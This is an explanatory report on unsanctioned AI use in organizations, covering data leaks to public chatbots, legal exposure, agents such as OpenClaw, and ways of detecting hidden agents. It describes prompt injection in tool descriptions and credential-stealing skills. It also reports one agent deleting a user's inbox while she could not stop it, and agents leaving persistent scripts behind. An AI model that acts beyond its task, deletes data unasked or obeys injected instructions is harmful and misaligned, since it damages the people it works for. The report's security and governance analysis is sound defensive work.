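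Two years later, Madhu Gottumukkala made a similar mistake as acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the US government's civilian networks. Soon after joining the agency in May 2025, he asked for permission to use ChatGPT. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, blocked the tool for most employees and offered its own chatbot, which kept their inputs inside federal networks. Gottumukkala got an exception and uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", according to TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico.

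Accounts of the dates conflict. Officials told Politico that security sensors detected the uploads in August 2025, with several automated alerts in the first week alone. CISA's spokesperson said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under a temporary exception and with the department's controls in place. Both accounts can be true only if the August alerts were for uploads made by mid-July.

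DHS reviewed whether the uploads had done any damage, but its conclusions are not public. Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala in February to ask which files were uploaded, what limits the exception was meant to have, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents. The uploads count as sanctioned only if the exception covered documents like these.

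Both organizations had let the people involved use the public tool, so neither case is a plain example of unsanctioned use, but the documents still left the organizations. The CISA uploads were detected because they crossed a network with sensors. An employee who typed the same text into a private phone would not have set off an alert.

### How serious are the leaks?

The infrastructure operators that CSIRO interviewed had many smaller incidents. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys to public assistants. One operator's logs showed "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT", and another had a privacy breach when someone shared code containing personal information. Several interviewees told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that such incidents did little damage, and one called them "real benign stuff". None had seen anyone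 leak data on purpose. They also thought their most sensitive systems were safe because only a few well-trained people could access them.

The interviewees were probably right that most incidents did no harm. Employees have pasted documents into public assistants for more than three years, and if a large share of those documents had reached competitors or criminals, more cases would have surfaced by now. But the absence of known harm is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies seldom learn, for example, that a rival has seen a price list. If a company's staff had pasted 10,000 documents and it always noticed harm but had seen none, it could be fairly sure that fewer than 3 in 10,000 such documents cause harm. If it noticed only one case in ten, which seems more realistic, the limit would rise to 30 in 10,000.

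The figure vendors quote most often comes from IBM's annual study of breached organizations. In the 2025 edition, one in five had an incident involving shadow AI. Breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organizations with high levels of shadow AI than at those with little or none. *IBM Data Puts $670K Premium on Shadow AI Breach Costs* (Blake, 2026) presents this average difference as an amount that shadow AI "adds" to each incident.

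IBM's comparison doesn't show how much unapproved AI use, or shadow AI, adds to the cost of a breach, though it may well add something. Organizations with a lot of shadow AI probably also have weaker access controls, poorer records of their data and slower detection, all of which make a breach more expensive. Suppose weak security adds $1 million to the cost of a breach and shadow AI adds nothing. If 87% of the organizations with a lot of shadow AI had weak security, compared with 20% of the others, the first group's breaches would still cost $670,000 more on average (0.67 × $1 million). IBM's one-in-five figure is a share of organizations that had a breach, so it doesn't give the chance that an ordinary company will have one.

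The 2026 headline figures don't show what happens to company data put into personal AI accounts. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of $4.99 million per breach, up 12% in a year, and its main findings on AI concern attackers who use it. IBM (2026) also announced that more than 20% of organizations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. That figure doesn't update the one in five from 2025, because an attack on a company's own AI system is a different event from an employee pasting a file into ChatGPT. Verizon's 2026 figure for AI use on work devices shows how many people could leak data, but not how much they leaked.

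### Personal data and trade secrets

Some legal consequences follow even if nobody misuses the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. A supplier that handles the data only on the controller's instructions is a processor, and the law requires a contract between the two. Business accounts fit this arrangement. Google handles business customers' prompts on the customers' instructions, and according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI offers a data processing addendum.

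With a personal account, the provider is itself a data controller. Google, for example, relies partly on its own legitimate interests, including improving its models, as the legal basis for using what people enter into Gemini. An insurer whose employee pastes a client's details into such an account has therefore disclosed them to another company that may use them for its own purposes. The insurer needs a legal basis for that disclosure and has to inform the client, but it can hardly do either if it doesn't know about the disclosure. If the client later asks the insurer to erase the data, the insurer can't erase the provider's copy.

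Entering personal data into a personal AI account can also be a data breach. The controller must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. The Dutch data protection authority said in 2024 that it had received several such reports, including one about an employee of a medical practice who had entered patients' data into a chatbot. Opting out of model training doesn't avoid the problem, because the disclosure happens when the employee submits the text.

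A single mistake matters less under trade secret law. In both the EU and the United States, this law protects information only if it is not generally known and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. An engineer who pastes a formula into a chatbot has not made it generally known. But if the company has long known that employees do this and has done nothing, an opponent in court can argue that it didn't take reasonable steps. The opponent could also point out that providers tell personal users not to enter confidential information. If the secret belongs to a client, pasting it may break a confidentiality agreement even if the information remains a trade secret.

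### Are the chats privileged?

Confidential communications between lawyers and their clients are normally protected from disclosure in court. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude did not have this protection. Bradley Heppner, a former company chairman facing fraud charges, had used a personal account to work out defense arguments and then passed the results to his lawyers. Federal agents found records of the exchanges on devices they had seized.

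Rakoff gave three main reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect chats, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Third, he had acted on his own initiative instead of on his lawyers' instructions, so the separate protection for material prepared for litigation also did not apply. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

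The ruling does not bind other courts, and they may not all follow it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a plaintiff who had no lawyer in an employment case. The judge reasoned that giving information to a software tool is not the same as giving it to an opponent. But the decision depended on the protection for litigation material, which people without lawyers can claim for their own work.

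The most likely problem for a company is that an employee asks a personal AI assistant whether a safety incident or a missed deadline makes the company liable. The other side in a lawsuit could demand that chat, and the company might not learn of it until then. If an employee pastes in a memo from the company's lawyers, the memo itself could lose attorney-client privilege. The company can reasonably argue that it hasn't, because the privilege belongs to the company and an ordinary employee usually has no authority to waive it.

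A business account would make an expectation of confidentiality more reasonable, because its contract can rule out training and restrict human review. Rakoff's other reasons would still apply, since the assistant would not be a lawyer and an employee who consulted it without a lawyer's instructions would be acting alone.

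## What changes when the unsanctioned tool is an agent?

An employee who uses a chatbot chooses what to paste into it and what to do with the answer, but an agent takes over much of both. It opens files, runs commands and sends messages under the employee's login, so a mistake by the model can do damage before anyone reads its output.

### From advice to action

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot how to tidy a shared folder of old customer files. The chatbot lists steps for the analyst to carry out. If those steps count any file unopened for a month as old, the analyst may notice before deleting anything. An agent given the same request deletes the files itself, and they may be gone before the analyst sees which ones it counted as old. Such misreadings are common, and they were the largest cause of wrong numbers in the workbooks that Poeltl and colleagues had agents build.

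Users can usually make an agent ask before it acts, but every question takes up some of the time they hoped to save. The security company UpGuard examined the permissions developers give their coding agents. SecurityBrief UK reports that one in five developers allowed unrestricted file deletion, and that nearly 20% of the settings files let the agent save changes straight to the main code repository, which skips the human review many teams rely on.

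Because an agent acts with its user's rights, it usually has far more access than the task needs. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* warns that on a developer's laptop, this access could include the keys to servers and the right to change source code. An analyst who wants help with one folder may give the agent access to email and payroll records as well.

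Outsiders can exploit this access. Agents read emails and web pages as they work, and a model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions that someone has hidden in those texts. Hiding instructions this way is called prompt injection. It may cause a chatbot to write a misleading summary, but it may cause an agent to send a confidential file to a stranger. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports 392 confirmed cases of prompt injection in the descriptions that tell agents what their tools do. Snyk, which sells security software, also checked 3,984 "skills" (instruction files that teach an agent how to do a task) from two public libraries. It found a critical security problem in 13.4% of them and confirmed by manual review that some were built to steal credentials.

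To finish a task, an agent may install a software package, schedule a script to run every night or connect to another service, and these changes can remain after the task is done. Many agents connect to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as a database search or a calendar. Canale and Soulis point out that, according to the protocol's documentation, a server on someone's computer "runs with your user account permissions". They call the scripts, servers and connections that agents create "second-order" shadow IT. The employee may see only the finished report and never learn that a nightly script now feeds it. Approving the agent doesn't prevent this, because an approved agent can also leave unapproved scripts behind.

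### OpenClaw

The best-documented case of employees adopting an agent on their own is OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Peter Steinberger created this open-source assistant, which runs on the user's own computer and connects to messaging services such as Slack, Microsoft Teams and WhatsApp (Tarre, 2026, *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*). It can browse the web, read and write files, manage a calendar and send emails on the user's behalf. In about a week in January 2026, more than 85,000 people starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub (Palo Alto Networks, 2026, *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*).

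Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* credits part of OpenClaw's spread to Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office files that came out the same month and drew attention to the less restricted OpenClaw. OpenClaw's creators called it "the AI that actually does things", and that ability was probably its main attraction. Employees could have it clear an inbox, while most employers still offered at most a chat window.

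Token Security (2026), a vendor, looked for the tool among its customers and within a week found employees using it at 22% of them. Like the MIT figure for personal chatbot accounts, this is a share of organizations, so it could reflect very few people. If every customer had 1,000 staff and users were spread at random, about one user per 4,000 employees would be enough to produce the 22% figure.

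Even a single user could expose a lot. Token Security describes a tool that needs broad access to email, calendars and documents, stores credentials in plain text and often runs on personal devices with no central logging. Many users had left its control page open to the internet, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The same article reports that the assistant began deleting the inbox of Meta's director of AI safety, who couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

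By mid-February, Meta and other large technology companies had banned OpenClaw over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behavior, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an incident record with an AI-written summary. The record also lists security flaws in the software, including one that let attackers bypass its login.

Meta seems to have objected to this particular tool, which it didn't control, and not to agents in general. By March its employees were using My Claw, an agent that could search their work files and chat logs and talk to colleagues' agents, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an 'AI Chief of Staff'* (Small, 2026). An in-house agent of this kind set off a security incident the same month. In August the company was preparing a consumer version of OpenClaw, according to The Information's *Ai Agent Hatch*.

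Suppliers also saw a market among employers who wanted agents but not OpenClaw's risks. In March, Nvidia introduced a set of services meant to make OpenClaw safer, and Anthropic let users start Claude Cowork tasks from their phones. In September, the OpenClaw project introduced a version for companies that separates trusted from untrusted work and adds finer permissions and audit records. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) writes that IT departments in most organizations still ban such agents by default and that deployment of persistent agents "remains limited". Lin gives no figures and is introducing a product meant to solve this problem. Red Hat and OpenAI were piloting the new version, which Lin considered ready only for internal trials.

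### How unapproved tools could multiply

Banning a product doesn't remove the scripts and connections its users have already created. Canale and Soulis use a simple model, with only illustrative numbers, to explore how these unapproved "artifacts" might multiply.

They begin with shadow IT before agents. Each month, *N* employees each adopt *k* unapproved tools on average, and a share *d* of the existing tools disappears because the organization removes them or people abandon them:

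next month's stock = (1 − *d*) × this month's stock + *k* × *N*

The number of tools stops growing when as many disappear each month as arrive, at *k* × *N* / *d*. If each employee adopts one tool every 20 months (*k* = 0.05) and 5% of tools disappear each month (*d* = 0.05), that is one tool per employee.

Agents change this in two ways. Employees can create tools much faster, so *k* gives way to a larger rate *r*, set at one artifact every two months (*r* = 0.5). In addition, some artifacts can create others without a person's involvement, such as an automation that calls a model and writes scripts. If a share *f* of the stock is agentic in this sense, and each of these creates *s* new artifacts a month, the stock adds *s* × *f* to itself for every artifact it contains:

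next month's stock = (1 − *d* + *s* × *f*) × this month's stock + *r* × number of agent users

The stock of artifacts keeps growing if *s* × *f* is larger than *d* and levels off if it is smaller. Suppose a fifth of artifacts are agentic and each of those creates one new artifact every two months, so *s* × *f* = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If 5% of artifacts disappear each month, an artifact lasts 20 months on average and creates an average of two more in that time. The stock then grows by about 5% a month even if employees create nothing new, and doubles in about 14 months (ln 2 / ln 1.05). If the organization raises *d* to 0.15, an artifact lasts less than seven months on average and creates an average of only two thirds of another. The stock then levels off at *r* / (*d* − *s* × *f*) = 0.5 / 0.05, or ten artifacts per employee.

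The table follows Canale and Soulis in assuming that the share of employees who use unapproved agents rises gradually, reaching 70% after a year.

| Unapproved artifacts per employee (illustrative) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents, 5% disappear each month | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| With agents, 5% disappear each month | 2.8 | 11.5 | 112 | No limit |
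| With agents, 15% disappear each month | 1.9 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 10 |

The explosive case depends entirely on *s*, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of it. They cite an analysis of MCP tools in which the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than only read or analyze, rose from 27% to 65% in little more than a year. This shows that agents increasingly act, but it doesn't show that the things they create go on to create more. Canale and Soulis don't claim that any organization is above the threshold. Their model leaves out limits such as employees' attention and computing budgets, which would take effect long before a company of 10,000 people had the 1.1 million artifacts that the second row implies after five years.

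The argument's less dramatic claim, that employees with agents create tools faster, is more convincing. If artifacts never reproduced (*s* = 0) and 5% still disappeared each month, the stock would also settle at ten per employee, because employees with agents create tools ten times as fast in the model. The factor of ten is invented, but agents clearly make small tools easier to build. In a McKinsey survey that Canale and Soulis cite, nearly a third of respondents said their organization had decided against buying a software product because it could build one with coding agents. Organizations already struggled to keep inventories of spreadsheets, which people had to make by hand.

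The model probably understates one danger because it treats abandoned artifacts as gone. Unlike a forgotten spreadsheet, a forgotten script may still run every night with a former project manager's access to the customer database. The model also counts that script the same as one that renames photos. An organization can remove dangerous artifacts only if it can find them, and it may gain more by limiting what agents can access.

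### How common are unsanctioned agents?

The evidence on how common unsanctioned agents are looks contradictory. The managers in the CSIRO study by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues knew of none. One said "It's just chat", and another said of agent platforms that "we're not seeing any of that at all". Yet security vendors report that agent tools are widespread on developers' computers.

Snyk's scan of nearly 10,000 developer environments, published in June 2026, is the largest of these sources. It found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of them and two or more AI coding tools in 43%. Canale and Soulis quote it as showing that servers were "outside the centralized inventory" of the company, but Snyk says only that they may be, and it reports no comparison with any company's inventory. The 50.8% would include environments where the employer had approved every server. The sample also included early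 adopters of Snyk's product for securing coding agents, who presumably use agents more than most developers.

Canale and Soulis also cite a Snyk estimate that security teams see only about a third of their organization's AI. Snyk counted AI components in 1.39 million code repositories and found about three times as many as a list of models alone would contain (*Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface*, 2026). This is a reason to list more than models, but it doesn't measure how many agents lack approval.

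Microsoft (2026) reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work, the only figure presented as a direct measure of such use. It comes from a Microsoft-commissioned survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals. The 29% is either what an unusual group of employees reported about themselves or their informed guess about what colleagues do.

| Source | Who or what it covers | What it counts | Result |
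|---|---|---|---|
| Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues | Managers at 27 Australian infrastructure operators, December 2025 to April 2026 | Unsanctioned agents that the managers knew about | None |
| Token Security | Its customer organizations, January 2026 | Organizations where any employee used OpenClaw | 22% |
| Microsoft | More than 1,700 data security professionals, published February 2026 | Use of unsanctioned agents by "employees" | 29% |
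| Snyk | Nearly 10,000 developer environments, published June 2026 | Environments with an MCP server, approved or not | 50.8% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the operators and Token Security's customers. If each of the 27 operators had a 22% chance of having an OpenClaw user, the chance that none did would be about 0.1% (0.78^27). So either such agents were rarer at the operators or the managers didn't see them.

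Both explanations are plausible. Water and energy companies work under strict security rules and employ relatively few software developers, who were the first to use agents widely. At least one operator had also switched off the agent features in its approved tools. But managers could easily miss unsanctioned agents, just as managers at one operator had missed the document-search systems their staff built. One interviewee said that administrators "can install anything", and another described developers installing tools before seeking approval. A third said staff used "Claude for coding", which could mean a chat window or Claude Code, an agent that runs commands, and a manager might not know which. The monitoring tools that interviewees mentioned mainly detect visits and uploads to public AI services, so an agent running on a laptop could easily go unnoticed.

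A reasonable guess is that unsanctioned agents were already common in early 2026 among developers who could install their own software and still rare among other office staff, though that may have changed since. The 2025 developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, described agents as "not yet mainstream", but the 2026 survey ranked the leading coding agents.

More recent vendor surveys don't establish how common unsanctioned agents are. *Unmanaged AI poses new ‘shadow agent’ crisis* (Gibson, 2026) cites research by the data-protection company Veeam in which 70% of organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa admitted that automated AI workflows handled sensitive data without full oversight, but those workflows could well have been approved. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) covers AI tools in general,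 not agents. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis still listed the prevalence of unsanctioned agents among the things that nobody had measured in the field. They propose measuring it by running their detector silently on a pilot group's computers for a few weeks.

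## What can an organization see of use it did not approve?

An organization usually has only partial records of unsanctioned AI use. Suppose an analyst at an insurer opens ChatGPT in a browser on a work laptop, signs in to a personal account, pastes in a table of claims and copies the answer into a report. The insurer may have a record of the visit and perhaps of the pasted table, but it has no record of the answer or of which paragraph of the report came from it.

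### Traffic and outgoing data

Large organizations commonly log which websites and online services their computers contact. Discovery software compares those logs with a catalog of known services. Microsoft's catalog has more than 31,000 entries, according to Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*, and by default the software can't discover an app missing from it. The data comes from computers and phones the organization has enrolled, as Microsoft explains in a product demonstration, so an employee's own phone normally doesn't appear.

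Network logs show which service a computer contacted and when, but encryption hides the questions and answers. Some monitoring products are also designed not to inspect this content. Cato Networks' *What is Shadow AI Discovery* says that its software does not inspect prompts or responses. The address doesn't always show whether the use was approved. A visit to ChatGPT may involve a personal account or the company's own, and a request to a model provider may come from an approved program or an unapproved script. An AI feature inside approved software may contact only the supplier's usual address, so the logs may not reveal its use. Compare the Cloud's *What UK IT Managers Are Actually Doing About Shadow AI*, a commentary on an online discussion among IT managers, adds that blocking AI websites stops working once ordinary search engines answer with AI.

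Researchers can infer more than this from encrypted traffic. *ANT* (2026) matched the network traffic of AI agents with logs of their actions, and found bursts of traffic near the start of each action. Canale and Soulis cite Weiss and co-authors, who reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses from encrypted traffic and inferred the topic of 53%. An employer would need equipment on the network path and models trained for each agent and provider. It would still get only a probability, without the user's name. This method also comes close to reading employees' conversations.

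Data loss prevention software reads content, so it could stop the analyst from pasting in the claims table. At one of the Australian infrastructure operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied, such software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. At ten minutes each, investigating them would take over 200 hours, more than one person works in a month. An alert means only that some text matched a rule, so 1,300 alerts could come from a few careless people or from hundreds.

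The software can't detect text that the analyst reads off the screen and types into a phone. It also does little about errors in the AI's answers, because it checks only what leaves the organization. A question about how a tax rule works contains nothing confidential, so it triggers no alert even if the answer is wrong.

### Devices, logins and expenses

A device inventory lists installed software, so it can miss chatbot use in a browser, which installs nothing, and home-made scripts, which run inside general-purpose programs such as Python that many computers already have. Canale and Soulis compared the evidence two agents left on the same laptop. The commercial agent Claude Code left all six types of evidence they distinguish, including installed files, settings and a history folder. A short Python agent left only two, its connection to the model provider and the commands it ran.

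An inventory also doesn't show whether anyone uses the software it lists or whether the supplier has added AI to it. Software that checks the settings of cloud applications can reveal unmanaged AI plug-ins, according to Bello and Hastings, but someone has to repeat the check whenever a supplier changes its product.

Login records show who signed in to the company's assistant and when, but they don't cover personal accounts. If a department that writes a lot never signs in to the approved assistant, its staff may be using another one, though they may not use AI at all. Bello and Hastings point out that the login system can still limit which files an employee can open and therefore paste into an outside assistant.

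Expense claims are an easy place to start because they show both the tool and the employee. At least one Australian operator knew about employees' AI subscriptions, since an interviewee expected to "get rid of people's subscriptions" once Copilot arrived. But only 18% of the AI users in the Melbourne survey paid for public tools, and some must have used their own money, so claims can reveal fewer than one in five.

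### Asking people

Employees are the only good source on what they did on their own phones and how they used the AI's answers, but getting them to talk is difficult. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organizations to use network logs to find out which unapproved IT is in use before acting. The British NCSC's September 2026 advice stresses finding out why staff use unapproved AI, which makes the risks easier to identify, according to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*.

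Punishing the first person who admits unsanctioned use would stop others from coming forward. The NCSC warns in its 2023 guidance on shadow IT that blame leaves an organization with "even less visibility". A promise not to punish anyone may not be enough, because employees who disclose AI use can still lose other people's trust. Some Australian operators tried to make conversations about AI use helpful to employees. When staff said they preferred ChatGPT or Claude, one operator told them they could turn on some of those models in Copilot.

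Staff surveys will miss some hidden use, while logs can overstate it because some of the visits they record are private or approved. Comparing the two gives a better picture than either alone, but both can miss someone who uses AI only on a phone and tells nobody. David Chismon of the NCSC warns that security teams "should not assume they are seeing the full picture", Infosecurity Magazine reports.

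### Behavioral twins

Security software often catches unknown malware by its behavior, but agents may be harder to detect this way. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands on the computer, and ordinary programs do this too.

Canale and Soulis divide what an observer can record about a program into its behavior and its identity. Behavior includes which other programs it starts and when it connects to the network. Identity is the name of the software and of the service it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they behave the same but differ in identity. For example, a script might keep a connection to Anthropic's models open and run commands. Its twin is the same script connected instead to a public index of software packages, which has nothing to do with AI.

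A detector that uses behavior alone must give the same result for any two programs that behave identically. If one is an AI agent and the other is harmless, the detector must either flag both, which raises a false alarm, or flag neither, which misses the agent. Canale and Soulis call this result trivial, but it matters in practice because harmless programs that behave in nearly the same way as agents are common on developers' computers. Installing a software package, for example, also downloads data and runs commands.

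Identity alone isn't enough either, because a program that connects to Anthropic uses a language model but may be a chat window that can't act on the computer. Canale and Soulis therefore look for a program that both contacts a known AI service and runs commands. They concede that a detector with richer behavioral data, such as the timing of a model's answer as it arrives, might separate many real agents from ordinary programs. The traffic patterns in *ANT* support that possibility.

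Identifying an AI tool isn't enough to determine whether its use is unsanctioned, because approval can depend on the user and the purpose. A detector can check the tool against an approved list, but it can't determine the purpose unless it also examines the employee's work.

### The detector test

Canale and Soulis tested their argument with Agent Detector, a free program they wrote for Windows. They built 12 synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection to an AI service open and sent harmless commands to the computer. The agents used invalid passwords, so the AI services refused every request. Nine other workloads were harmless: three behavioral twins, five common developer tasks and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting. They ran everything five times on one laptop and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the method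 flagged it in most runs.

| Method | What triggers it | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of names | The name of a known AI program | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavior rule | A script-running program that has an encrypted connection and runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behavior rule | Any program that has an encrypted connection and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
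| Agent Detector | A known AI service, combined with behavior, settings and other traces | 12 | 0 |

Both behavior rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. On the laptop, the broad rule also flagged a popular code editor and the part of Windows that displays folders. The list of names found the real AI tools on the laptop but none of the synthetic agents, because they were not known products.

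False alarms like these add up in a large company. Suppose 100 of 5,000 laptops run an unsanctioned agent, and a behavior rule flags 75 of those but also 10% of the other 4,900. It would raise 565 alarms, and only 75 of them (13%) would be correct. Agent Detector shows the user a notice they must acknowledge, so each false alarm would interrupt someone who had done nothing wrong.

Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs. Canale and Soulis had also changed two of its rules after earlier results on the same workloads, so some of the cases were not a fresh test. Nine harmless workloads are too few to rule out frequent false alarms, because a detector that wrongly flagged 28% of such programs would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the nine (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05). The test does clearly show that the behavior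 rules fail on twins, as the argument predicts.

The scans also ran within seconds of each agent starting, whereas in normal use the program would run hourly. In a separate experiment, 15 of 40 scans at random moments detected an agent that was active only intermittently. The method depends on a list of AI services that someone has to keep up to date, and it covers only the computer on which it runs. Canale and Soulis designed it to find agents that employees use in good faith, not agents that people try to hide.

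The scan takes about a sixth of a second, so time is no obstacle. But it identifies at most a tool and its user. It doesn't show which reports or spreadsheets the tool helped produce, which an organization needs to know when something goes wrong.

### Recalling faulty work

Suppose the insurer discovers that an AI model has been misreading dates. The company writes the day first, so 03/04/2026 means 3 April, but the model read it as 4 March. A date such as 25/04 would reveal the error, because there is no month 25. But for 132 dates in a year, swapping the day and month gives a different valid date. The day is 12 or lower on 144 dates, and on 12 of those the day and month are the same number. If the dates in the insurer's files are spread evenly over the year, the model gets 36% of them wrong (132 ÷ 365) without any visible sign.

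If staff used the company's assistant and their sessions were fully logged, the company can search for every session in which that version of the model handled files with dates. It can then ask those employees where they used the answers, correct the affected documents, and warn everyone who relied on them, much as a carmaker uses serial numbers to recall cars with a faulty part.

If staff used personal accounts, the company has no such list. Suppose they wrote 40,000 documents while the model had the fault. Checking each for ten minutes would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. The company could ask employees to search their chat histories, but this would help only if they had kept the chats and were willing to admit to them.

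The company might never discover the fault, because four wrong deadlines in four departments look like separate typing errors unless a record shows that the same model handled all of them.

Even with central logs, a company may not be able to recall every faulty document. The logs need to include prompts and answers, since sign-in records alone wouldn't show which sessions involved dates. If the company deletes chats after 30 days, it can't trace an error from March that someone notices in June. The logs also don't show what happens after an employee copies an answer into a document, so finding later copies depends on memory or a note in the document. If 40% of the 240 faulty documents came from personal accounts, the company would find 144 through the logs and leave 96 in circulation.

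### Compliant on paper

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call the wider problem "assurance erosion". The rules for infrastructure operators assume that an organization knows the limits of its systems, can observe risky activity and reconstruct it later, and can identify who is responsible. Informal AI use undermines these assumptions without changing the organization's official documents. The organization may therefore look compliant but lack evidence that its oversight works.

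Australian law, for example, requires infrastructure operators to register their assets and run a risk management program. A water company's register could accurately list every system it owns and still omit the public chatbot an engineer used to draft part of a regulatory submission. An auditor who compared the register with the company's systems would find nothing wrong, and the problem would emerge only if the auditor asked how the engineer arrived at a particular figure.

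Assurance erosion can also reinforce itself. Interviewees often justified tolerating informal use by saying it had caused no visible harm, and one said their organization had "not seen enough risk yet to pull that trigger" and ban it. The researchers warn that each harmless episode makes informal use seem more routine, even though no one has formally accepted the risk.

The concept is plausible, but the interviews don't show that it has caused a failure. The researchers inferred some of the risks from gaps in the operators' controls. Most of the incidents that interviewees described were data uploads, not audits or investigations that failed for lack of evidence.

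### What looking costs

Monitoring AI use means monitoring employees, which the law restricts. Under the EU's GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for it. Canale and Soulis think this will usually be the employer's legitimate interest in protecting its systems. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. The employer must collect no more than it needs, tell employees what it collects and, if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to their rights, assess its impact first. French law also requires employers to tell employees about a monitoring device beforehand and, in companies with at least 50 employees, to inform and consult the works council before introducing one. France's data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.

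Canale and Soulis conclude that these rules favor a detector like theirs, which collects the names of tools and never reads prompts or files. They have an interest in that conclusion, but they acknowledge that an hourly record of active tools becomes a timeline of when each person works with an agent, so the employer has to decide how long to keep it and who may read it.

Tracing the misread dates required the full text of old sessions, but privacy law pushes employers to collect less data and delete it sooner. This conflict is easier to manage with a company assistant, because the employer can tell staff in advance that it logs their work there and how long it keeps the logs. The employer has a much weaker case for reading a personal account, which may also contain questions about an employee's health or plans to leave.

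Employers also disagree about how openly to monitor. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft, in guidance for its tool that finds AI agents on company computers, promises that users "are not notified or affected". They prefer to notify users, because many don't know that a policy exists and so can't follow it. Their notice reappears at every scan while the agent remains, and they admit that people may tire of it. They haven't tested whether the notice changes what users do.

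The freelancers in Almog's experiment accepted less of an AI's useful advice when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Employees might likewise avoid the company's assistant if their manager can read its logs. An employer could reduce this effect by letting only security staff and investigators read the logs and by keeping the logs out of performance reviews.

Several Australian interviewees feared that strict controls would push AI use onto personal devices, where, as one said of bans, "we can't see it at all". Many operators therefore chose to monitor use and talk to staff instead of blocking tools. Monitoring could also drive use onto phones if employees fear getting into trouble. The interviewees' concern was not based on a measured effect, and an employer's own logs can't easily confirm it. If visits to public assistants fall after the company announces monitoring, staff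 may have stopped using them or may have switched to their phones. A matching rise in sign-ins to the approved assistant would suggest that some had moved there, but it wouldn't show how many still used another assistant on their phones.

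## Who is accountable when unsanctioned AI work goes wrong?

An organization may have to pay for a mistake even if it can't find out which tool produced it. Suppose an employee of an insurer uses a personal ChatGPT account to check whether a customer's policy covers flood damage. The employee passes on a wrong answer, and the customer relies on it and loses money. The employee, the manager who assigned the work, the insurer and OpenAI might each be accountable in some way. Whether the lack of approval matters depends on the kind of accountability.

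| Does the lack of approval change the answer? | Employee | Manager | Firm | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying outsiders for harm | Little, though the employer may try to recover more | Little | Usually not, it is liable either way | Yes, it is harder to hold liable |
| Discipline at work | Yes, it is an offense in itself | Yes, if the manager knew | It decides the penalty | Not involved |
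| Professional duty | No, whoever signs must check | No, the duty to supervise remains | Hardly | No such duty |
| Moral responsibility | Yes, if the rule was clear and workable | Yes, if the manager knew and let it continue | Yes, if it left staff no good alternative | Hardly |

### Why the employer usually pays

Employers are generally liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. English lawyers call this vicarious liability. An employee who breaks an instruction is normally still acting in the course of their work. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the road in front of a rival, whose bus overturned. The court held the company liable because the driver had been doing the company's work, though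 in a forbidden way. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), the Court of Appeal reached the same result for a dairy whose milkman had let a 13-year-old boy help on his round, despite notices at the depot forbidding it.

US law is similar. Judges often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law. It treats an act as outside the scope of employment only if the employee was pursuing an independent course of conduct and did not intend it to serve the employer. The insurer's employee wanted to answer a customer, so a ban on ChatGPT would not protect the insurer. If it did, any employer could escape liability by forbidding careless work.

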